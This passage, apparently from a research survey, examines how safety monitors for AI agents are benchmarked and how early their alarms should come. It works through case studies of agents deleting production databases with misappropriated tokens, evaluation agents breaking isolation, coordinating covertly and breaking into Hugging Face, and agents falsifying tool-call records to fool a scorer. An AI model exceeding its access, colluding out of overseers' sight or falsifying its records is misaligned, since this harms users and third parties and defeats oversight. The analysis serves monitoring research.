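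Hindsight can also make a monitor look better than it is. Researchers often have a language model write the runs, and a model that is given the ending may hint at it in how it words the early steps. The first drafts of *PreAct-Bench* had this problem. A monitor that relies on these hints will do well on the test but worse on real agents, whose early steps aren't written with a later mistake in mind.

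### Building pairs that differ at one step

Matched pairs deal with hindsight by using two runs that are identical up to a known point, so knowing the ending doesn't help the labeller judge the steps before it. In Gu and colleagues' 512 pairs, that point is set before the runs are written. A language model first writes a specification with the access policy, the participants, the intended violation and the three landmarks. It then writes the harmful run from the specification, followed by the twin, which first departs from the harmful run at the boundary. The model then reviews the pair and admits it only if the harmful run breaks the policy at the intended step and the twin doesn't. Of the 512 pairs, 328 target mistakes that the monitor was making at the time, and the other 184 fill gaps in the range of violations.

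An advantage of these runs is that nobody has to search them for the boundary afterwards. A weakness is that GPT-5.6 serves as the author, the writer and the reviewer, so a mistake about what a policy permits may recur in all three roles.

*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds larger groups of runs. A planning model picks a type of risk and a set of tools, then writes a plan that should mark exactly one action as the first unsafe one. Zheng and colleagues discard plans that mark none or several. They simulate the harmful run, keep everything before the unsafe action, and generate two new endings. In one the agent refuses, and in the other it notices the risk and finishes the task safely. They also add a separate harmless run that uses the same tools. For the customer-data task, the agent would attach the working file in the harmful run, decline to send anything in the first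 alternative, and attach only the summary in the second. In the separate run, it might send a customer a routine invoice.

These groups teach a monitor a different lesson than Gu and colleagues' pairs do. When the risk comes from an instruction planted in the shared prefix, runs with safe endings contain it too, so the monitor can't treat its presence as proof that the agent will obey. In Gu and colleagues' pairs, the agent may do the same thing in both runs while a fact about the situation changes, such as whether the policy allows this consultant to receive personal details. The monitor then has to check the action against the policy. The separate harmless run guards against a cruder shortcut, treating a tool as dangerous because it often appears in harmful runs. Luo and colleagues guard against a similar shortcut with harmless commands that imitate the form of malicious ones.

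Zheng and colleagues also try to keep the ending out of the early steps. The model that writes the agent's thoughts doesn't see the description of the risk, but the model that writes its actions sees the full plan.

Another problem is that labels for harmless steps usually come without a reason. If a monitor wrongly flags an agent for saving a working file, the label "continue" comes with no explanation of why saving the file was acceptable. Gu and colleagues have the monitor write a rule for each recurring kind of false alarm. They keep a rule only if it clears at least half of a sample of those false alarms and none of a set of similar real violations, including the harmful halves of matched pairs. For example, they would reject a rule that working files are always harmless if it also cleared a run in which the agent saved the file to leak it.

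The pairs have limits as training data. The two runs in each pair diverge at one clear moment, so the pairs represent a leak through a wrong attachment much better than a slow drift like the one in the admissions example. They also over-represent some risks. Of the 10,815 records that Zheng and colleagues generated and kept, 63% involve instructions planted in material the agent reads. Most of the quality control is automatic. Zheng and colleagues checked 100 runs from an independent dataset by hand and tested their monitor on them, but they note that this did not audit the training labels.

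### How far people agree

If careful people disagree about a label, a monitor that disagrees with it may not be wrong. The raw share of cases in which annotators agree is a poor guide, because two people who label almost everything as harmless will agree most of the time without looking. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The annotators of *PreAct-Bench* had an alpha of 0.464, so they disagreed a little more than half as often as they would have by chance. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.8. *PreAct-Bench* falls below both thresholds, so a difference of a few points between two monitors on it is very weak evidence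 that one is better.

In *HINTBench*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) found moderate agreement on whether to accept or reject a run, which should have been an easier question. Their benchmark covers harmless requests in which the agent itself makes a serious mistake, such as sending private notes to the wrong contact. They made most of the harmful runs by inserting one to three errors into safe ones, so they knew where the errors were. Three annotators then judged each of 1,147 candidate runs, both harmful and safe. Pairs of annotators agreed in 81% of cases, but chance would have produced about 58%. Fleiss' kappa, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.54, which means that the annotators closed 54% of the gap between chance and perfect agreement.

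That figure describes agreement about whole runs, but testing early warning requires knowing how often three people would independently have picked the same step.

Wang and colleagues kept only the runs that all three annotators accepted, and discarded 331 on which they disagreed. This makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it probably makes the benchmark easier than real work. A company can't discard the runs its staff would disagree about, and those may well be the runs where it is hardest to judge when to raise an alarm.

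### Can a model find the right step?

Since models now do much of the labelling, it matters whether they can find the step where a run went wrong. Wang and colleagues gave models complete runs, averaging 24 steps, and asked them to list the risky steps and assign each one of twelve error types. An answer counted as correct if it had the right type and was within three steps of the labelled step. The F1 score combines the share of labelled steps that the model found with the share of its answers that were correct.

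The best model in the main comparison, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 36.7 out of 100, and 37.9 without extended reasoning. People trained on the same guidelines who hadn't seen the labels scored 73.2.

Some of the shortfall comes from putting an error in the wrong category after finding the right step. In one run, an agent's search for a hotel's address fails. The agent then says it has retrieved all the addresses and supplies an invented one. Wang and colleagues classify this as a factual error because the address is made up. If the agent had claimed only that the search succeeded, they would have classified it as an error about the state of the task. A labeller could easily confuse the two. When Wang and colleagues ignored the category, the best model scored 58.2 and people scored 89.6.

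For timing an alarm, an error's location matters more than its category, so 58.2 is the more relevant score. But the scoring is generous because it accepts any answer within three steps of the error. That window covers seven steps, or 29% of an average run. In the six-step customer-data run, "step 3" would count as correct wherever the error was. A model that scores well may still be too imprecise to distinguish a signal at step 3 from one at step 5.

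Longer instructions don't reliably improve location scores. When Wang and colleagues replaced five broad categories of error with the twelve specific ones, the score of a weaker model, Qwen3-32B, rose from 37 to 51, but GPT-5.5's fell from 56 to 52. Giving models more room to reason changed the scores only slightly. GPT-5.6, which labelled Gu and colleagues' data, is newer than any model in this test and may be better at the task. Still, the results are a good reason to compare its labels with labels from people who haven't seen the model's.

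### What the benchmark check leaves out

Gu and colleagues tested their labels against the safe and unsafe labels that came with the benchmarks. For each of 14 monitors, they calculated the share of unsafe runs flagged at any point and the share flagged no later than the labelled harm step. If the labeller had placed the harm too early, many timely alarms would have counted as late, and the second share would have been much lower than the first. For 12 of the 14 monitors, the two shares differed by at most 2.3 percentage points. The main exception was a monitor that flagged 43.7% of unsafe runs but only 24.4% in time, which Gu and colleagues attributed to its tendency to raise the alarm after the harm.

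This is fairly good evidence that the harm steps don't come too early, but it can't show whether they come too late. If the labeller had chosen the last step of every run, the two shares would have been identical, which would have counted as a perfect result. Gu and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.982 between two summary scores, one using each share, but both scores include the same figure for harmless runs, which accounts for some of the correlation.

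The check does not use the signal step, so moving every signal in the data three steps earlier would change neither share. The evidence for the signals is therefore one model's judgement and another's approval. A claim about how early a monitor could have objected depends on the signals, because the harm step shows only whether an alarm came in time.

### A procedure that these results support

The results suggest separating two jobs that most of these projects combine, finding the harm and judging the steps before it. An annotator needs the whole run to find the harm, because they have to know what went wrong and whether anyone could have reversed it, but an annotator judging an earlier step must not know what went wrong. A sound procedure would look roughly like this.

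1. One group of annotators reads complete runs and marks the harm step.
2. A different group judges the earlier steps. They see the request, the policy and the full history up to the step in question, but nothing later. They get harmful runs and benign twins in random order, so that being asked about a run isn't a clue.
3. At least two people judge each step independently. They choose between "continue", "ask", "stop" and "undecidable", and quote the evidence for their choice.
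4. The researchers compare the labels of each harmful run with those of its twin up to the point where they part. Systematic differences there mean that information about the ending has leaked.
5. They publish the agreement between annotators separately for the signal, the boundary and the harm, along with how many steps apart the annotators typically were.

"Undecidable" means that the prefix doesn't contain enough information to tell whether the agent needs stopping or questioning. It differs from "potentially unsafe", which means that there is a risk, and from disagreement between annotators. If one annotator chooses "continue" and another "ask", the researchers should keep both answers, since the disagreement shows how contestable the step is. In the customer-data run, step 3 is the most likely to be labelled undecidable, because an annotator would see personal details going into a working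 file and might not know whether the task needs them. Steps 1 and 2 would get "continue", and step 5 would get "stop" from anyone who could see the attachment and the policy.

If the monitor raises no alarm at an undecidable step, that shouldn't count as a miss. But researchers should still report how often it raises an alarm at such steps, because otherwise it could flag all of them without penalty. They should also record the outcome of the run in a separate field, so that a model that estimates probabilities can learn how often undecidable prefixes end badly without anyone labelling the danger as visible.

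None of these research groups has tried the whole procedure, which would be expensive. Three judgements on every step of a benchmark the size of *HINTBench* would come to about 43,000. In a cheaper version, a model would propose the landmarks, and people would judge only the steps around them plus a random sample of other steps, without seeing the model's proposals. The random sample is needed to find landmarks the model missed.

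## How much warning did real incidents give?

Researchers wrote or simulated most of the runs in these test sets, so the early steps contain whatever warning the writers put there, deliberately or not. Real incidents are a better guide to how much warning to expect. Accounts of four incidents from 2026 are detailed enough to place the signal, the boundary and the last preventable step, at least roughly. In three, a coding agent destroyed a developer's data. In the fourth, hundreds of agents in an OpenAI evaluation attacked another company.

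### PocketOS: a search for a token, then one command

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage their bookings. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, a coding agent deleted its live database. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The fullest account comes from the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, written a little over a day later. In Crane's account, the agent

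1. ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing,
2. went looking for an access token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task,
3. used the token to send a single command to Railway, the company hosting the data, which deleted a storage volume.

The volume held the live database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know it could also delete data.

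The signal is the search in step 2, which is much like the token search in Anthropic's incident log. The boundary could be the moment the agent took a token meant for another purpose, since that materially enabled the deletion. On a stricter reading, the boundary is the deletion itself, which broke a standing rule against running destructive commands the user hadn't requested. The last preventable step is the deletion command, before Railway executed it. A monitor therefore had at least one step of warning, and more if the agent opened several files during its search. Crane published the command but not the full transcript, so the warning time in seconds is unknown.

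Press reports obscure this. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, gives nine seconds as the length of the whole incident, which would leave almost no time for the search. Mallett also wrongly writes that Anthropic operates Cursor; Anthropic only supplied the model. Both Mallett and OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) mention a 30-hour outage, but in Crane's post, 30 hours is how long Railway had gone without saying whether it could recover the data. By then, PocketOS was running again from a three-month-old backup.

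Railway did recover the data, as its employee Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab adds that anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that interface.

With that delay, the agent could have taken the same steps and a person could still have prevented the loss two days later. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, which would have been early enough. So the last preventable step depends on the system the agent is acting on as well as on the agent, and on which harm is being considered. Railway's recovery prevented the permanent loss of the data, but it came too late for the rental businesses whose customers arrived on Saturday morning to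 collect cars and found no record of their bookings.

### A live database in place of a disposable one

In July 2026, a developer connected Claude Opus 5 to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and fix problems without supervision. The account comes from *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report based on the developer's Reddit post. Its title quotes the agent's message: "The database is destroyed. It's my fault."

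The agent was reworking some pages of the site. It created temporary files and ran several commands with Prisma, a tool that manages the structure of databases. It then ran a Prisma command that compares two versions of that structure. To do this, Prisma needs a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that it empties and rebuilds. The agent gave it the address of the live database instead. Prisma emptied that database and began rebuilding it from outdated instructions. All 22 tables lost their contents, and two disappeared altogether because the old instructions didn't include them.

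Here the signal, the boundary and the last preventable step are all the same command. Nothing in the account suggests that the earlier steps differed from ordinary work. Developers routinely run a harmless version of this command that differs only in using the address of a real scratch database. A monitor could have distinguished the two only if it had the information that the address belonged to the live database and that Prisma erases whatever database it is given in that position. It could probably have gotten the first fact from the run, since the agent had been working on that database all along. It would have needed the second fact beforehand, and the command's name, "migrate diff", sounds like a harmless comparison.

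The agent raised the first alarm. A few minutes after the command, it wrote that it had to stop and check for possible damage, and then told the developer what had happened. The warning let the developer start restoring the site from backups and other sources, but it came too late to protect the database.

### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

The third case has the weakest evidence, a single developer's Reddit post that has since disappeared. The developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* (September 2026).

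SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an agent that was repairing software for analysing historical stock-option data. The agent completed most of its tasks. One task was to rebuild a testing environment that contained junctions, which are Windows links that look like folders but point to files stored elsewhere. The agent treated the links as real folders and followed them into the live files. It also damaged the project's Git repository, which stores the history of every file, so the developer couldn't recover earlier versions from it.

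Clearing out an old testing environment before rebuilding it is normal, so a monitor reading the commands would probably not have flagged them. A monitor could have seen the danger by checking on the disk where the folders led before the agent deleted anything, but a monitor that only reads the transcript can't do that. If the agent had listed the folders and the list had marked the links, the prefix would have contained a signal. Otherwise, the signal, boundary and last preventable step again fall on the same action.

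In this case, unlike the others, the damage built up gradually. The agent deleted about 470 files per second on average. If the rate was steady, stopping it after 20 seconds would have saved four-fifths of the files, although the agent might already have damaged the repository. If a single command did all the deleting, a monitor that runs only between steps would have acted too late, and saving the remaining files would have required something that could interrupt a running command.

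### Sixty hours before the attack on Hugging Face

The fourth incident gave far more warning. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in attacking software. Agents working on them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to find out how the exercises were scored. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent each other. Wijk and Cotra work for the independent evaluator METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research.

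The table combines their timeline with two other sources. The events in May and on 19 July come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the alert on 27 June comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's technical report. Times are in UTC, and some are approximate.

| Date | Event | Distance from the first intrusion |
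|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on a shared internal service | 60 days before |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using this message board, and some forbidden internet access | About 6 weeks before |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to agents using the board and let the evaluation continue | 2 weeks before |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity causes an outage. OpenAI investigates and replaces the service, which erases the board | 5 to 7 days before |
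| 7 July, 21:00 | The new evaluation runs begin | 80 hours before |
| 8 July, 17:00 | By this time, agents are messaging each other again | 60 hours before |
| 9 July, 08:00 | An agent looks for a way into restricted data on Hugging Face, then asks the others for login credentials | About 45 hours before |
| 10 July, 09:40 | Another agent finds working credentials and shares them | 19 hours before |
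| 11 July, 04:40 | First intrusion into Hugging Face | – |
| 11 July, 16:00 | Agents begin running their own code on Hugging Face's servers | 11 hours after |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks the agents out | 2 days after |
| 19 July | A security alert prompts the investigation in which OpenAI discovers what happened | 8 days after |

OpenAI meant to keep these agents isolated from each other, so in the July runs the first message between them was both a warning sign and a breach of that isolation. The last chance to prevent the whole attack came just before 04:40 on 11 July. But most of the damage came later, and stopping the agents at noon that day would still have kept them from running code on Hugging Face's servers.

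The sixty-hour lead is for the incident as a whole. The lead within a single run, from its first sign to its first act against Hugging Face, could vary widely because agents joined at different points. About seven hours before it sent its first message, the agent that set up the main message board found that it could write to the shared service. Agents that discovered the board after the attack was under way joined in very quickly. A monitor that read each run separately would have had little time to catch them, even though the board had been active for days.

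People at OpenAI had time to respond, and some saw warning signs. The team that noticed the board in late May did not alert the leaders who handled the July outage, or at least those leaders did not grasp what the agents were doing. On-call staff investigated the June alert and decided that the evaluation could continue. An earlier alarm would have helped only if the person receiving it had recognised that agents exchanging notes could lead to an attack on another company. According to Axios, OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response, but only "with the benefit of hindsight".

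The timeline has some weaknesses. OpenAI chose which dates the outside investigators could cover, and it could redact their report. Wijk and colleagues reconstructed many of the times themselves. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and about 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran that same model. The order of the main events is probably reliable, since it fits OpenAI's account, but the exact times are less certain.

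In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some records of their own tool calls, so that the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. The investigators found only small tests of this technique, and the agents seemed to be trying to fool an automated scorer, not people. Still, a monitor that relies on the transcript so far could miss a harmful action entirely. Agents had to set up the falsification through actions that remained visible in the transcript, which is another reason for a monitor to raise an alarm early, while the record is still reliable.

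### What agents wrote before and after they acted

Crane asked the PocketOS agent why it had deleted the database. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, hadn't checked, and had broken its rules. Crane calls this reply a confession, and it made the story famous, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. A language model asked to explain an earlier action writes a plausible explanation based on the record available to it. The agent could have given the same reply even if it had never considered which environment the deletion would affect.

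A transcript would make some of the reply easy to check, such as whether the agent read Railway's documentation before deleting the volume. But it can't settle what the agent "guessed", which matters for working out when a warning sign first appeared. If the agent thought it was removing a test volume, its reasoning beforehand may have looked like routine cleanup and might have made a monitor less suspicious. In *Agents can do destructive actions unprompted*, Zenity Labs, a company that researches agent security, declines to say what caused the PocketOS deletion without seeing the agent's instructions, tool calls and results.

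What an agent writes before it acts is much more useful to a monitor. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent wrote that it was using a leaked token against a third party, "potentially outside intended scope", and that this was "arguably unauthorized". The agents went ahead anyway. OpenAI also describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its task concerned a different target. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. A monitor could recognise the problem from these messages while it still had time to stop the action, whether or not they reveal the agents' real motives. A person might have been able to respond within six minutes, but only if they were already watching.

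### Which incidents gave a usable warning?

The four cases compare as follows.

| Incident | Signal | Boundary | Last preventable step | Lead from signal to harm | Could a person have responded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The search for a token | Taking the token, or the deletion | The deletion command | At least one step, time unknown | Only by stopping the command before it ran |
| Live database used as a scratch copy | The command itself | The same command | The same command | None | Only by checking the command before it ran |
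| 48,218 files | Links on the disk, perhaps not visible in the run | The deletion | The start of the deletion, though a quick stop would have saved many files | None, unless the agent had listed the links | In time to save some files |
| Hugging Face | The first message between agents | The same message | Just before the first intrusion | About 60 hours | Yes |

In the two cases with an earlier sign, the agents misbehaved before they caused the main harm. The PocketOS agent took a token that Crane had created for another purpose, and OpenAI's agents communicated when they were meant to be isolated. In the other two cases, the agents appear to have been doing their assigned work and misjudged what an action would affect. Until that action, they behaved much as they would have in a harmless run.

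This matches Anthropic's distinction between overeager agents and agents that misjudge the effects of an action. Overeager agents would plausibly give more warning, because an agent that works around an obstacle often has to break a small rule before it can break a larger one. An agent that confuses two databases doesn't need to do anything unusual first. Four incidents are too few to establish the pattern, but they suggest that even a perfect monitor of earlier steps might not prevent simple mix-ups. To catch those, a monitor would have to check the action itself and what it would affect.

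The speed of the harm is separate from the length of the warning. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to read an alert, understand it and intervene. But a person could have stopped it if the software had held the command for review, or if Railway's 48-hour delay had applied. A long warning is useful only if the sign is clear enough for someone to act on. At OpenAI, people had weeks and still didn't stop the agents.

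### What incidents cannot show

All four cases became known because they ended badly. The OECD counts the PocketOS case as an incident because the deletion "caused direct harm" to the company and its customers. If the agent had found a token, used it to fix the credential mismatch and finished its task, there would have been no OECD entry, blog post or news story. An incident report can show that a sign came before the harm, but not how often the same sign appears when nothing goes wrong.

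The usefulness of a monitor that raises an alarm whenever an agent searches for a token depends heavily on how many harmless runs also contain such a search, which is unknown. Suppose that one run in 10,000 ends in a deletion like the one at PocketOS, and that every one of those runs contains a search for a token. If one harmless run in 10,000 also contains one, about half of the alarms will be real, but if one in 100 does, only about 1% will be. The PocketOS incident is equally consistent with both rates. Coding agents frequently run into login problems, and looking for the right credentials is often part of the job, so one in 100 may well be closer to the truth.

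Incident reports also never include a matching harmless run that began the same way. Zenity Labs built a pair of artificial transcripts that were identical for their first 12,704 tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads. After a later message, one escalated towards blackmail and the other did not. Somebody who read only the escalating transcript might still find the shared part ominous.

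Collections of incidents can also make early warnings look rarer than they are. A dangerous run that people stop because they noticed something early usually doesn't become a public incident. Imagine 100 dangerous runs, half of which give an early sign. If people stop 90% of the runs with a sign and 10% of the runs without one, 50 runs end in harm, and only 5 of those had a sign. Someone studying only the incidents would conclude that 10% of dangerous runs give a warning, when the true figure is 50%.

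News coverage adds another bias, because a deletion that takes nine or 103 seconds is more newsworthy than one that takes an afternoon. The very quick destruction in three of these four incidents is therefore weak evidence of how fast agents usually cause harm. Similarly, the involvement of Anthropic's models in all three deletions does not show that those models delete data more often than others. Comparing deletion rates would require knowing how many developers use each model for comparable work and how often they report problems.

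Investigators also know what they are looking for. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI searched its earlier training runs with monitors that it had improved "using the hindsight of our investigation", and found that unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during one run. This doesn't show that a monitor without that hindsight would have flagged the same messages at the time.

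The OpenAI case is unusual because it includes at least some data on how many agents did not join the attack. The company launched tens of thousands of agents on these exercises. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, and about 700 of those went on to join the attack. Of the 533 agents already active on the board in the hours before the attack, more than 90% joined. On these figures, using the board strongly predicted taking part.

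But these agents were reading each other's messages and recruiting each other, so they are closer to one large incident than to 700 separate ones. We can use the figures to study how an attack spread once it had begun, but not to estimate how often a message board leads to an attack. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and the attack on Hugging Face didn't begin until July. An alarm at the first message would have been justified because the agents' isolation was broken, but there was little basis then for predicting the attack.

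Another of OpenAI's figures shows how a strong early predictor can still produce many false alarms. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises. Those exercises made up 22% of the total but 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the board. An agent given one of them was therefore much more likely to end up on the board, and OpenAI could have identified these exercises before the runs began. But if the company had spread, say, 20,000 agents evenly across all the exercises, about 4,400 would have had an unsolved one. Even if every agent on the board had been among them, a monitor that flagged all 4,400 would have been wrong about nearly three quarters of them.

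Even this much is not available for the PocketOS signal. A company that keeps its agents' transcripts could find the missing number by searching ordinary sessions for agents that hit a login error and then looked for other tokens, and counting how many of those sessions ended without harm.

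## How should the timing of an alarm be scored?

Researchers usually score a monitor by the share of runs it classifies correctly, which ignores when the alarm came. An alarm raised an hour after customer data leaks counts as correct, just like one raised before the leak. In tests by Gu and colleagues, Qwen3Guard, a general filter for harmful text, flagged 43.7% of unsafe runs overall but only 24.4% of unsafe runs in time, so more than two in five of its correct alarms came too late.

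### One alarm, five scores

Suppose a monitor raises its first alarm at step d = 3 of the customer-data run, when the agent saves the personal details. The boundary is at step b = 5, and the last preventable step is h = 6.

The simplest measure is the lead, h − d, which is three steps here. Dhodapkar and Pishori average it over the violations their monitor detected and report 3.7 steps. Lin and colleagues use the first hazard step as h and report two figures. One is early recall, the share of unsafe runs in which the first alarm comes strictly before the hazard. The other is

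mean lead = average of (h − d) over the runs where d < h.

This average leaves out the misses, so a monitor that catches 10 of 100 harmful runs eight steps ahead scores higher than one that catches 90 of them three steps ahead. The published figures don't always follow the formula. On three of the four test sets, the mean lead of Lin and colleagues' monitor is below one step, which is impossible if every run in the average has a lead of at least one. They probably counted runs without an early alarm as zero on those three sets.

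A second approach fixes the false alarm rate first and then measures recall. Lin and colleagues take the monitor's highest score in each of n harmless runs, sort these scores from low to high, and use the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. With 99 runs and a target false alarm rate α of 10%, that is the 90th score. A new harmless run then has about a 10% chance of setting off an alarm, provided it resembles the 99. Lin and colleagues' monitor flagged 3.7% of safe held-out runs from the collection used to set its thresholds, but 29.4% of safe runs from another test set.

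Recall at a fixed false alarm rate doesn't show when the alarms came. *PrefixGuard* compares its monitor with older methods at a nominal false alarm rate of 10%. On three of four test sets, two of the older methods caught 81% to 100% of failed runs on average, but raised the alarm just before the run ended.

Timely recall is the share of harmful runs with d ≤ h, which sets a deadline for the alarm. An alarm at any of the six steps of the customer-data run would meet it. Gu and colleagues also use Youden's J, which is recall minus the false alarm rate, both counted per run. Replacing recall with timely recall makes J account for the deadline.

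The distance from the boundary is the average number of steps between b and the monitor's first order to stop. If the alarm at step 3 was an order to stop, the distance is 2. An order at step 7 would have the same distance, although the agent would already have sent the file.

*PreAct-Bench* scores a prefix instead of an alarm. The monitor sees the first p% of the steps before the overt exposure step and gives one verdict on where the run is heading. The score, called Prefix Foresight F1, is

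F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If the exposure happens at step 5, the monitor would see steps 1 and 2 at p = 50 and steps 1 to 4 at p = 100. A live monitor can't calculate what percentage it has seen, so the measure is useful for comparing models but doesn't describe how much warning anyone would get.

All of these measures except recall at a fixed rate depend on someone labelling the right step. Lin and colleagues had two people review the hazard step on three test sets. The reviewers chose the same step in 80% to 88% of cases and came within one step of each other in 90% to 95%. Both started from a language model's draft, so people working from scratch might agree less often. A difference of a few tenths of a step between two monitors is therefore weak evidence that one warns earlier.

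### What a monitor can score without knowing anything

Imagine a monitor that ignores the agent and raises an alarm at random on a share q of steps. The chance of at least one alarm in n steps is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q = 15% and n = 10, this is 80%, so the monitor stops four in five ten-step runs, whether they are harmful or harmless.

The table compares this monitor with two others on equal numbers of harmful and harmless ten-step runs. In the harmful runs, step 10 is the boundary, the first hazard, and the last preventable step.

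| Measure | Flags every run at step 1 | Fires at random on 15% of steps | Stops only the harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean lead of early alarms | 9 steps | 6.0 steps | No early alarms |
| Early recall | 100% | 77% | 0% |
| F1 on steps 1 to 9 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Timely recall | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| False alarm rate per run | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Timely recall minus false alarm rate | 0 | 0 | 100 points |
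| Mean distance from the boundary | 9 steps | 5.8 steps | 0 steps |
| First alarm at step 9 or 10 | 0% | 8% | 100% |

The monitor in the last column prevents every harm and interrupts nobody, yet it ranks worst on the first three measures. Timely recall by itself can't distinguish it from the monitor that flags everything.

If half the runs are unethical, a monitor that flags every run has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 score is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 = 0.667. Two small models in *PreAct-Bench*, Qwen3-0.6B-Instruct and Gemma3-4B, average exactly this score. Qwen3-0.6B-Instruct scores 0.667 in all five subject areas, so it almost certainly flagged nearly everything. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, scores only 0.455 and missed 62% of the unethical runs. But if 8% of runs were unethical, about 90% of its alarms would be right, compared with 8% for a monitor that flags everything.

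Real monitors show the same effect. Lin and colleagues removed parts of their system to see what each contributed. The full version flagged 9.8% of safe runs on one test set and had a mean lead of 0.61 steps. A version without the first stage of training flagged 92% of safe runs, and its mean lead was almost twice as long, at 1.18 steps. If they counted misses as zero, the mean lead in runs with an early alarm was similar for both versions, at roughly 1.8 and 1.9 steps, so most of the gain came from raising early alarms in more runs.

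Of Dhodapkar and Pishori's 357 runs, all 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with 6 of the 157 in system administration and debugging. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run at its first step, and no others, would have caught 180 of 186 violations (97%) and flagged 20 of 171 safe runs (12%). On its 72 test runs, their monitor caught 94.7% of violations and flagged 11.8% of safe runs. The rule would match the monitor without looking at anything the agent did, and would have the longest possible lead. The monitor may well use more information than the type of task, but these scores can't show that it does.

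Youden's J handles most of these cases well. Gu and colleagues point out that it is zero for a monitor that flags everything, nothing or a random share of runs. But a monitor that fires at random on individual steps scores zero only if harmful and harmless runs are equally long. If harmful runs have ten steps and harmless runs have five, firing on 15% of steps flags 80% of the harmful runs and 56% of the harmless ones, for a J of about 25 points. Gu and colleagues' own monitor, the best open-source one in their comparison, scores 54.4. Studies therefore need to report the lengths of both kinds of run.

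### The same fault in another field

Researchers who look for anomalies in time series, such as readings from a spacecraft, had this problem earlier. An anomaly there usually covers many consecutive readings. Under a scoring rule called point adjustment, a detector that flags any one of those readings gets credit for all of them. A random alarm is therefore more likely to hit a longer anomaly, just as a random monitor has more chances in a longer run.

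*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim et al., 2022), a peer-reviewed conference paper, showed that random scores can look as good as the best methods under this rule. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) reproduced the result on artificial data, where random scores reached an F1 of 0.89.

One remedy is to limit when a detection counts. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (Sørbø and Ruocco, 2023) describes a version of point adjustment that credits only alarms within the first k readings of an anomaly, which makes random guessing much less successful. For agents, we can similarly count a first alarm only if it falls within a short window before the harm. In the table above, this cuts the random monitor's success rate from 80% to 8%.

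Lyu also tested the measures that replaced point adjustment. A single random attempt did not easily score well on any of them, but the best of several did on some. On the most lenient measure, the best of three random attempts came close to the best real detector on a quarter of the data series, and the best of 41 did so on 98%. Measures based on precision were much harder to inflate this way, because the precision of random alarms stays near the base rate. Testing a monitor with many thresholds or training runs and publishing the best result could inflate a timing score in the same way. Gu and colleagues guard against this by training their smaller monitor three times, and J varied by less than a point across the runs.

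### Is a longer lead better?

Dhodapkar and Pishori count a longer lead as a strength because nobody can "unsend an email". The keyword filter they tested reacts only when the agent calls a dangerous tool, which is often too late. Lin and colleagues also treat a higher mean lead as better. They argue that evidence of a slowly building risk is weak at first, but a monitor that accumulates it can act before the hazard becomes explicit. Both groups also report false alarms, so neither thinks every early alarm is good.

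Gu and colleagues take the opposite view. They call an alarm "timely" if it comes at the last preventable step or one step before, since it prevents the harm and stops at most one harmless action. They call an alarm two or more steps ahead "early", and consider fewer early alarms better. Their main argument is that a harmful run and its benign twin share the same opening steps, so an alarm during those steps would also stop the benign run.

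They are right when a monitor can check each action before it executes and block it reliably, because an earlier alarm then prevents no further harm. In an example from Lin and colleagues, an agent is upgrading a company's servers, and its last step is a dangerous firmware command planted by an attacker. The monitor lets two harmless actions through and blocks the command before it runs. No monitor could do better, but this counts as a failure in early recall because the alarm does not come strictly before the hazard.

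An earlier alarm is better when the response takes time, when the last check might fail, or when the monitor runs only after each action. A person needs minutes to read an alert and investigate. Under Gu and colleagues' rule, an alarm at the first message between the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have been far too early, although it would have given OpenAI about 60 hours to act.

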